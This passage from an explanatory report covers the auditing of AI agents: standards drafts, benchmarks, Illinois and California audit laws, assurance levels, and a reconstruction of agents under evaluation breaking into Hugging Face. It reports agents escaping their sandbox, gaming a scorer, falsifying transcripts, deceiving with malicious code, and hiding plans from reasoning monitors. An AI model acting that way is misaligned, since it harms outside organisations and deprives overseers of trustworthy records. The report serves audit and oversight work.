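The proposition is too strict if "needs" covers every field that a rule mentions. P-7 mentions a recipient, but if a complete grant log showed no grants, the auditor could find a violation without knowing who received the email. The proposition is correct for fields without which the auditor can establish neither "comply" nor "violate".

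Nobody can recover a field that the system never recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. Signing the log afterwards doesn't rule out changes made before it was signed. A second record may contain the missing field, as the gateway's log does for recipients, but the auditor has to match its entries to the agent's. This is harder for tx-31 because the agent didn't log the correlation identifier.

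### What the IETF and OWASP ask for

The distinction between a chat confirmation and a grant comes from work at the IETF. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing identity and permission standards to agents. An IETF working group adopted this draft and replaced it in September with one called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Both drafts are works in progress and create no legal duties.

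Under the July text of the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a confirmation in the agent's interface is not authorization by itself. Software that follows the draft must link the confirmation to a grant from the authorization server. The server can request approval separately, for example by sending a notification to the user's phone, so that the agent never handles the user's credentials. According to the draft, approvals in the middle of a task may need more design work because the existing protocol for such requests doesn't suit them well.

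The draft also requires tamper-evident audit logs with at least these seven items:

- the agent's identifier;
- the user or system it acts for, if any;
- the resource or tool;
- the action requested and the authorization decision;
- the time and a correlation identifier;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause.

The recipient and the attachment are not on this list, so a firm could log every required item for tx-19 and still nobody could check P-7 from the log. As Zhao reads it, OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* fills part of the gap, because its entry ASI02 calls for logging arguments of this kind. The IETF draft also leaves policies and compliance criteria to each firm, though it requires policies to be versioned and open to review. This is reasonable for a general framework, but a firm could follow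 the whole draft without having a rule that an auditor could test.

A separate IETF draft on audit architecture notes that existing audit mechanisms often record isolated events but do not consistently show who delegated a task, what the user intended or how permissions changed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome, plus a hash chain and optional signatures. A common format would make logs easier to compare, but it would not reveal actions the agent never logged.

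### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidance that affects a different claim, that the deployed agent is the one the firm documented. To check this, an auditor would compare the identifiers in the run's records with the documented versions of the model, tool definitions and controls such as the approval gate.

According to Zhao, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. The project's original scope included systems as a possibility, but NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed narrowing it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger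 system-level guidance*. The objection applies here because the approval step belongs to the system around the model, so a firm could complete NIST's templates without finding a field for it. Zhao suggested to NIST that developers should document what determines whether an action takes effect. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and says the next revision may be final.

A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), concerns claims that rest on test scores. It was open for comment until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method for building evaluations suited to an organisation's own objectives. Zhao quotes the draft's warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets".

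Zhao's own benchmark, CatchBench, has this problem. One part tests methods for flagging agents that have more permissions than their tasks need, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A set of rules that cite OWASP guidance scored 0.654 overall, while flagging everything scored 0.601. On individual sources the rules scored between 0.411 and 0.961, and on two of the six they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On the source where the rules scored 0.961, a method that looked only at the order of items in the configurations scored 1, so the rules' high score there is poor evidence that they can recognise excessive permissions. Zhao advises buyers to ask for results from each source alongside a trivial baseline such as flagging everything.

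### DEMM-Bench: having records and having enough

An organisation may have traces, signed ledgers and valid log files but still be unable to reconstruct a particular decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple checks fail to distinguish having such records from being able to reconstruct the decision. Solozobov, an independent researcher, generated 64 synthetic cases covering eight types of record, including provenance graphs, delegation tokens and logs from tool firewalls.

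For each case, the benchmark asks whether the records establish eight properties of one decision:

- who acted;
- on whose authority;
- what the action was and what limits applied;
- which policy applied;
- what the decision was based on;
- which data or resources it touched;
- which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use;
- how strongly the evidence is verified.

Eight cases have complete records. The other 56 each have one of seven defects, such as a missing approval chain, a missing policy or conflicting identities. The correct answers come from a fixed set of rules rather than human judges.

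Solozobov's main measure is the overclaim rate, the share of all cases in which a check wrongly calls the evidence sufficient.

| Check | Called sufficient | Wrongly | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 of 64 | 48 | 75% |
| A record has a valid format | 56 of 64 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger or signed record exists | 40 of 64 | 32 | 50% |
| All four common types of document exist | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |
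| The record passes a validator for its type | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |
| A scorer examines each property | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |
| Always answer "sufficient" | 64 of 64 | 56 | 87.5% |

Each of the first three checks accepted every case with a missing approval chain. An auditor who relied on them would accept the evidence for tx-23 because the agent has a log, without noticing that the grant is missing.

Every check gave the same answer in all eight cases with a given defect, so the 75% means that the check failed on six of the eight conditions Solozobov chose. A different choice of conditions would change the rate, so the percentages don't estimate how often real audits go wrong. The results also don't show that stricter checks of whole records are inadequate. Solozobov argues that a valid provenance graph can still lack the policy, but the validators never accepted such a graph in these cases.

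The scorer that examined each property did no better on whole cases than the validators or the checklist of documents. Its advantage is that it can identify what is missing, but it judged only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It was right about whether the records established who acted in 48 of 64 cases, the same score as always answering "sufficient". It did worst on cases with conflicting identities, where it judged a quarter of the properties correctly.

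## What the records showed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the synthetic cases in DEMM-Bench, the break-in was a real test of what people can establish from records. OpenAI's systems had recorded much of what the agents did, and its staff had seen warning signs since May, but the company did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

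For each safeguard in this case, an auditor would need to check whether it recorded the action, whether anyone reviewed that record in time, and whether the safeguard or the reviewer could have prevented the action.

### From the first messages to the public disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. They could install software from a shared package server running Artifactory. Some agents discovered that they could leave each other messages on this server, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

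The dates below come mainly from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave messages on the package server and reach the internet through it | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
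| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity | Responders find the break-in and take the server offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing with a rebuilt server; agents reach the internet again within a day | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
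| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | The monitoring tool, at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face was therefore the first to notice the intrusion, but people at OpenAI had seen what led up to it. On 27 June, responders established that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, with hindsight.

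### How two companies' records identified the attacker

In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had detailed evidence of the attack but did not know who was behind it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

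Hugging Face used a language model to review the large number of events in its logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the guardrails of hosted models couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so the company ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own hardware. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes Hugging Face's report that it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The attacker's own software therefore wrote much of the evidence, and the count leaves out any actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, a claim that depends on complete records.

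OpenAI identified its own agents in four steps:

1. The alert of 19 July led its staff to an account on an outside storage platform where the agents kept files.
2. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could replace them.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.
4. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server, and the same storage account, in its investigation.

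Each company's records served as a second record for the other, although neither had planned this. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, or on 16 July according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, to ask as a customer whether the breach had affected its own data. If the two companies had compared server names in that first conversation, they might have connected the breach to OpenAI's agents days earlier.

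### How METR reconstructed what the agents did

OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their joint report appeared as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and on Redwood Research's website.

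OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it free use of a model worth about $400,000. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the internal research model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

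The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each was a trace of one agent's run that also contained its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. They went through the material as follows:

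1. They checked whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had first selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping the first, which it had selected by searching for the board's address.
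2. They repeated the test with 100 messages from the period of the attack. This time they found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the probable author of another six. They could not trace the last one.
3. They estimated when each action took place. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR used moments when an agent had seen the current time and filled in the times between them. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times for checking the method.
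4. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. They then read selected examples.

The second step tests completeness the same way that sampling from the mail server's list does. One failure in 100 means, with 95% confidence, that agents outside the set wrote at most about 4.7% of the messages. But the sample came from the board, so it would miss any agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR also estimates that the transcripts contain only slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because some end early and others lost material when an agent's environment reset.

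The third step showed that the transcripts did not record when each action happened. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct those times. An investigator may therefore only be able to estimate whether an agent read a message before it acted if the two events are in different transcripts.

METR could still establish the scale of the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

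### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face could learn something about the agents' purpose from their actions. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. But investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to learn what the agents hoped to find.

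Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers, although OpenAI ran no such check.

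METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When limited to one main motive for each agent, it labeled about 60% as seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or transcripts.

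OpenAI says instead that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report addresses the disagreement. METR's account is based on more detailed evidence, but its investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. Both accounts assume that the agents' written reasoning reflects what drove their behaviour.

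METR's choice of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records adds to the doubt, because the same model was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack and so was analysing the conduct of other copies of itself. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. METR noticed no lies in the model's work but is not confident that it would have detected them. However, people could not have read so much material in six days, and the message-tracing test gives some independent support for the scale of the incident, but not for the agents' motives.

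### Altered and missing records

Many of the agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Some made a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests, but it warns that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

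The agents' preparations for tampering were visible in the transcripts, and METR found no evidence that they had manipulated their reasoning or rewritten earlier entries. An auditor could therefore see when an agent became able to falsify its record, but could not trust the commands and results recorded after that. Only a second writer's record could show what actually ran from then on.

OpenAI's report says that no attempt to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. METR says the agents altered the transcripts it received. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, but the reports don't say whether they do.

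The message board is also open to some doubt. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the package server. METR saw only failed attempts to delete messages and considers it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, but METR had no transcripts from 19 July. OpenAI reports that the agents read 956 secrets that day, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. It doesn't report that they used those credentials, but an attacker who holds them may be able to interfere with the tool.

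OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July, but METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. METR's report is therefore good evidence about the week of the attack, but only weak evidence of how the behaviour began.

### Which safeguards could have stopped the attack

The table applies the questions about recording, review and prevention to the safeguards that OpenAI describes.

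| Safeguard | Did it leave a record? | Did anyone review the record in time? | Could it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network controls | Yes, at least enough to date some blocked and successful connections later | OpenAI reports no review before the attack | They blocked a direct connection, but not the route through the package server |
| Package server | Yes, including the agents' messages | Partly, in May, June and early July | Yes, if the agents had found no flaw in it |
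| Web cache, which gave some runs limited internet access | Yes, it logged requests | OpenAI doesn't say | It did not control the route used in July |
| Security monitoring tool | Yes, its alerts | Yes, on 27 June and 19 July | Only if staff acted on the alerts |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | The transcripts contained the reasoning, but OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on other uses | Not until after the attack | Only by alerting staff |
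| Filters and automatic review used in OpenAI's products | No, OpenAI ran the tests without them | There was nothing to review | Possibly |

The 27 June alert is the clearest example of activity that was recorded and reviewed but not stopped. The tool worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. A more complete or better protected log would not have changed that advice. Stopping the run might not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI launched new agents on 7 July. It would have helped more if someone had asked, before testing resumed, why agents could talk to each other.

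On 5 July the responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. Agents reached the internet through a different flaw within a day of the restart. The evidence was enough to identify one way out, but not to establish whether there were others.

OpenAI argues that other safeguards would have worked. It says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also has an automatic review, in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. When OpenAI applied this review to some of the agents' runs, it found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

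These claims, like a rerun of April's messages through May's gate, describe how later tools perform on old records whose contents OpenAI already knew. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, so nobody can tell whether staff would have taken the alert seriously. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. An agent that could disguise its commands might have shown the gate a harmless command, unless the gate had already blocked the preparations.

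METR could not test any of this, because the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside its scope. The evidence about how the safeguards operated in July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which ran them. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for investigations into which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes.

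### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes to recording, review and prevention, some of which were still in development in August.

| Purpose | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Recording | A common minimum of monitoring across research systems, covering identities, networks and the systems that manage them; more sensors on the machines that run agents |
| Review | Monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use during training and evaluation, with the goal of covering every workload where a model has tools; a notice to staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding, and a call at any hour for the most severe ones |
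| Prevention | Tighter limits on network access; tools that stop evaluations by type of task or agent; automatic shutdown if staff don't respond to a call |

The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The rule applies to alerts from the reasoning monitor, but the June alert came from a different tool. If the rule had covered that tool, the June run would probably have stopped, because the alert was genuine. OpenAI says it is also developing rules for when security signals must go to more senior staff, and deciding who may halt an evaluation.

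If the process works as planned, a pause would come about an hour after a concerning finding. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the alert. The agents had taken nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face machine to administrator control of several systems, so a pause within an hour of that command could have limited the damage considerably.

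OpenAI also plans automated probes that regularly check whether its controls are working. Like the tester's forbidden emails, these could provide evidence of operating effectiveness before an incident. The plan does not mention tamper-evident logs, an exact time for each agent action or copies of the records kept outside the company. The plan would help OpenAI notice the next incident sooner, but outsiders would still depend on OpenAI for most of the evidence.

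### Two cases that came to light later

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack within days. Two other cases from 2026 took longer to emerge. In one, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier.

The other case, in June, involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least a month later, so any logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

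## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

METR could examine OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI chose which weeks it could see. Developers usually set the terms of outside access in this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can also heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. From 2028, an Illinois law will give auditors a right to see the largest developers' internal material. California regulates the auditors instead, and several companies have promised to give outsiders access voluntarily.

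### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires a yearly independent audit of large AI developers, which goes beyond the safety and reporting rules that California and New York already had (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it (Daily Herald).

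The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The email agent's leaked spreadsheet falls far below this threshold. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

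The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the Act that requires developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. Complying with a framework means operating it, so if the framework says that a monitor reviews every internal agent run, the auditor has to find out whether the monitor did so, not just read the policy. The Act doesn't specify whether the auditor's conclusion must cover the whole year or only one date.

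Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The audit provisions do not mention logs or traces. An auditor checking the monitor could argue convincingly that its logs are necessary, but those logs may not exist, because the Act does not require a developer to log its safeguards or to keep such logs for any period.

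To protect trade secrets or security, a developer may also require auditors to read material on its premises and may limit note-taking, copying and removal. If an auditor read 100 alerts on the developer's screen and found that staff had answered three late, but couldn't take notes, nobody could check that finding later. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require working papers that another auditor can follow. It doesn't specify whether the developer's restrictions or the auditing standards prevail if they conflict.

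The auditor's report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and state the audit's methods and the kind of information examined. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer makes the redactions, describes and justifies them as far as secrecy allows, and keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted.

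A developer that fails to have the audit done, or doesn't follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue. Refusing an auditor access is not a separate violation, though the Attorney General could argue that an audit without access isn't the audit the Act requires.

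### California: rules for auditors, not for audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a voluntary official status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must consider a failure to maintain adequate documentation when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any company. The law also gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues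 over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

AB 1405 is compulsory, but only for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A law-firm article on Mondaq lists what the auditor's report must contain:

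- the scope and objectives;
- the results and supporting documentation;
- remedies for any deficiencies;
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards;
- the limitations of the audit;
- a signed and dated statement of compliance with the law.

The fourth item concerns operation, so auditors need records to assess it for a past period. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years, so if they copy a sample of a safeguard's log, the sample may survive long after the developer has deleted the log. The Illinois restrictions on copying could prevent auditors from keeping such samples if one engagement had to serve both states.

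On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed things up. The IVO criteria are now due by 1 May 2027. For the auditor registry, the Mondaq article gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also calls for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four possible measures:

- placing IVOs on site at frontier developers;
- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
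- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- extending incident reports to cover any loss of control over a model.

Evaluators on site could watch safeguards operate and see logs before anyone deleted them, which neither of the September laws provides for.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't apply to general-purpose models as such. Providers of those models have separate duties, and can show how they meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security is for the most capable models.

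Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It keeps documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release, and it keeps records about serious incidents for at least five years. It must also be able to show the AI Office the main decisions in its risk management. Most of this is evidence of design and testing. The documentation list does not include a log of each decision a safeguard made.

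The code is more specific about access to models. To help monitor a model after release, signatories give independent evaluators the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

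Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. According to a column in the Financial Express, Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The columnist, an investor, still suspects that both companies want to keep some control over what the public learns, and the evaluators' contracts will be better evidence of that than the companies' statements.

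Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy also provides for outside review, in some circumstances, of the risk reports in which the company explains how dangerous it considers its models. A reviewer can find weak reasoning by reading a report, but needs the underlying records to check its facts.

| Arrangement | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor has a legal right; the developer sets security conditions | The developer must publish, but makes the redactions |
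| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, through its contract with the auditor | The auditor delivers its report to the developer |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office can request documentation; the developer admits evaluators | The developer publishes summaries where necessary |
| White House accord | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, through its contract | The evaluator, if the contract follows the promises |
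| Review of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, which appoints the reviewers | The reviewers are to comment publicly |

### Four levels of assurance

None of these arrangements specifies how much evidence is enough. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much to rely on it. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

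| Level | Duration and cost | Main evidence | What it can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system; company statements; some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
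| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; hardware attestation; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Perhaps late 2027 |

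At the first level, auditors largely accept the company's statements and make little use of records of safeguards in operation. At AAL-2, they read release checklists and logs of how staff escalated problems, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. They would typically conclude that the company followed its release gate for a particular deployment. They still assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the upper two levels protect against a developer that falsifies its logs, and neither was feasible when the paper was published.

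The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. Answering its questions about compliance and internal controls seems to require at least AAL-2, but by these estimates an audit at that level costs about as much as the maximum penalty for skipping the first audit. Developers will presumably have other reasons to comply, since a lawsuit by the Attorney General would be public.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead. An auditor may test the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. An auditor who had tested only ChatGPT in June 2026 would have learned nothing about the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Settings may also change after the audit, components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company may protect its public service well but its model files badly.

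Auditors can look for systems that the company hasn't mentioned by using compute accounting, which tracks what the company's processors were doing. Suppose a developer has 10,000 processors, which provide 7.2 million processor-hours in a 30-day month. If the training runs and services on the developer's list, plus idle time, add up to 6.5 million, the auditor can ask about the remaining 700,000. This is similar to comparing the gate's log with the mail server's list, and it also requires a trustworthy count, in this case of the processors. The technique is difficult, and at the lower levels auditors will probably have to accept the company's figures without checking them.

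Even a good audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and fast-changing settings continuously and automatically. They also suggest that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The yearly report under the Illinois Act has no expiry date, although the developer may replace the audited model within months.

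### Safeguards inside the model

Alignment training, which is meant to give a model acceptable goals and habits, produces no verdicts for an auditor to sample. The developer's training logs can show that the training took place, but an auditor has to compare versions of the model to find out what the training achieved. The higher levels of access make this comparison possible.

Suppose the auditor sends the same 1,000 forbidden requests to three versions of a system:

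| Version | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, filters off | 950 |
| Refusal training, filters off | 50 |
| Refusal training, filters on | 2 |

In these invented results, training stopped 900 of the 950 requests that the first version fulfilled, or about 95%, and the filters caught 48 of the remaining 50. An auditor who saw only the finished product would know that two requests got through, but not how many each safeguard had stopped. Even at AAL-1, auditors should be able to switch off the filters. Access to the version without this training takes more negotiation, because that version would be dangerous if it leaked.

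The comparison gives a rate for these requests. To apply that rate to the model customers use, the auditor also has to confirm that it is the same model that was tested, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the outputs. Brundage and colleagues propose that, from AAL-2 upwards, auditors also use some access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test.

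Refusals are easier to test because an auditor can write down what the model should refuse. Testing whether a model would deceive its developer if it had the chance is much harder. Such behaviour may be very rare, and 1,000 trials with no deception would show with 95% confidence only that it occurs less than about 0.3% of the time in similar conditions. A developer that runs 10 million agent tasks a month could still have up to 30,000 that involve deception. At AAL-3, auditors would also use interpretability research to try to read a model's internal computations directly, but they can't yet use it to certify that a model has no hidden goals.

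### The model's written reasoning as a record

A model's written reasoning comes closer than any other record to showing why the model did something. METR used it to study the motives of OpenAI's agents, and Brundage and colleagues list access to it among the evidence even for AAL-1.

A record of what an agent wrote will probably matter in Illinois too. Developers there must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. These incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A command log may show that an agent stopped a monitoring program, but whether it meant to evade the monitor or was trying to free memory may be visible only in what it wrote.

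However, this record is soft evidence in Ng and colleagues' terms, because the model writes it about itself. The record may leave out considerations that influenced the model. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing about forbidden plans, the model can learn to omit the plans from its written reasoning and still carry them out. Some products also store or display only a summary of the reasoning.

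An auditor should therefore give more weight to signs of misconduct in an agent's reasoning than to their absence. A written plan to disable a monitor is strong evidence of intent when another system's log shows that the monitor then stopped. If the transcript contains no such plan, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't intend to disable the monitor. This evidence is a little stronger if the developer says it never trained the model on the content of its reasoning and the auditor confirms this in the training records.

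An auditor can measure monitorability, the extent to which someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. The auditor collects runs in which the model is known to have misbehaved, gives the reasoning to the developer's monitor and counts how many runs it flags. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 such runs with one version of a model and 60 of 100 with the next. A month without alerts is then much weaker evidence that the model behaved well, although the monitor's log looks the same. An audit that relies on the model's reasoning has to repeat this measurement for every new version.

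### How a safety case combines tests, logs and argument

Because no single kind of evidence is enough, developers can combine their evidence in a safety case, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies the safety of a system. Engineers of safety-critical systems used safety cases before AI developers did.

A developer might claim that no agent in its internal tests can reach the internet unnoticed for more than an hour (an invented figure). It would then break the claim into parts and supply evidence for each.

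| Part of the claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
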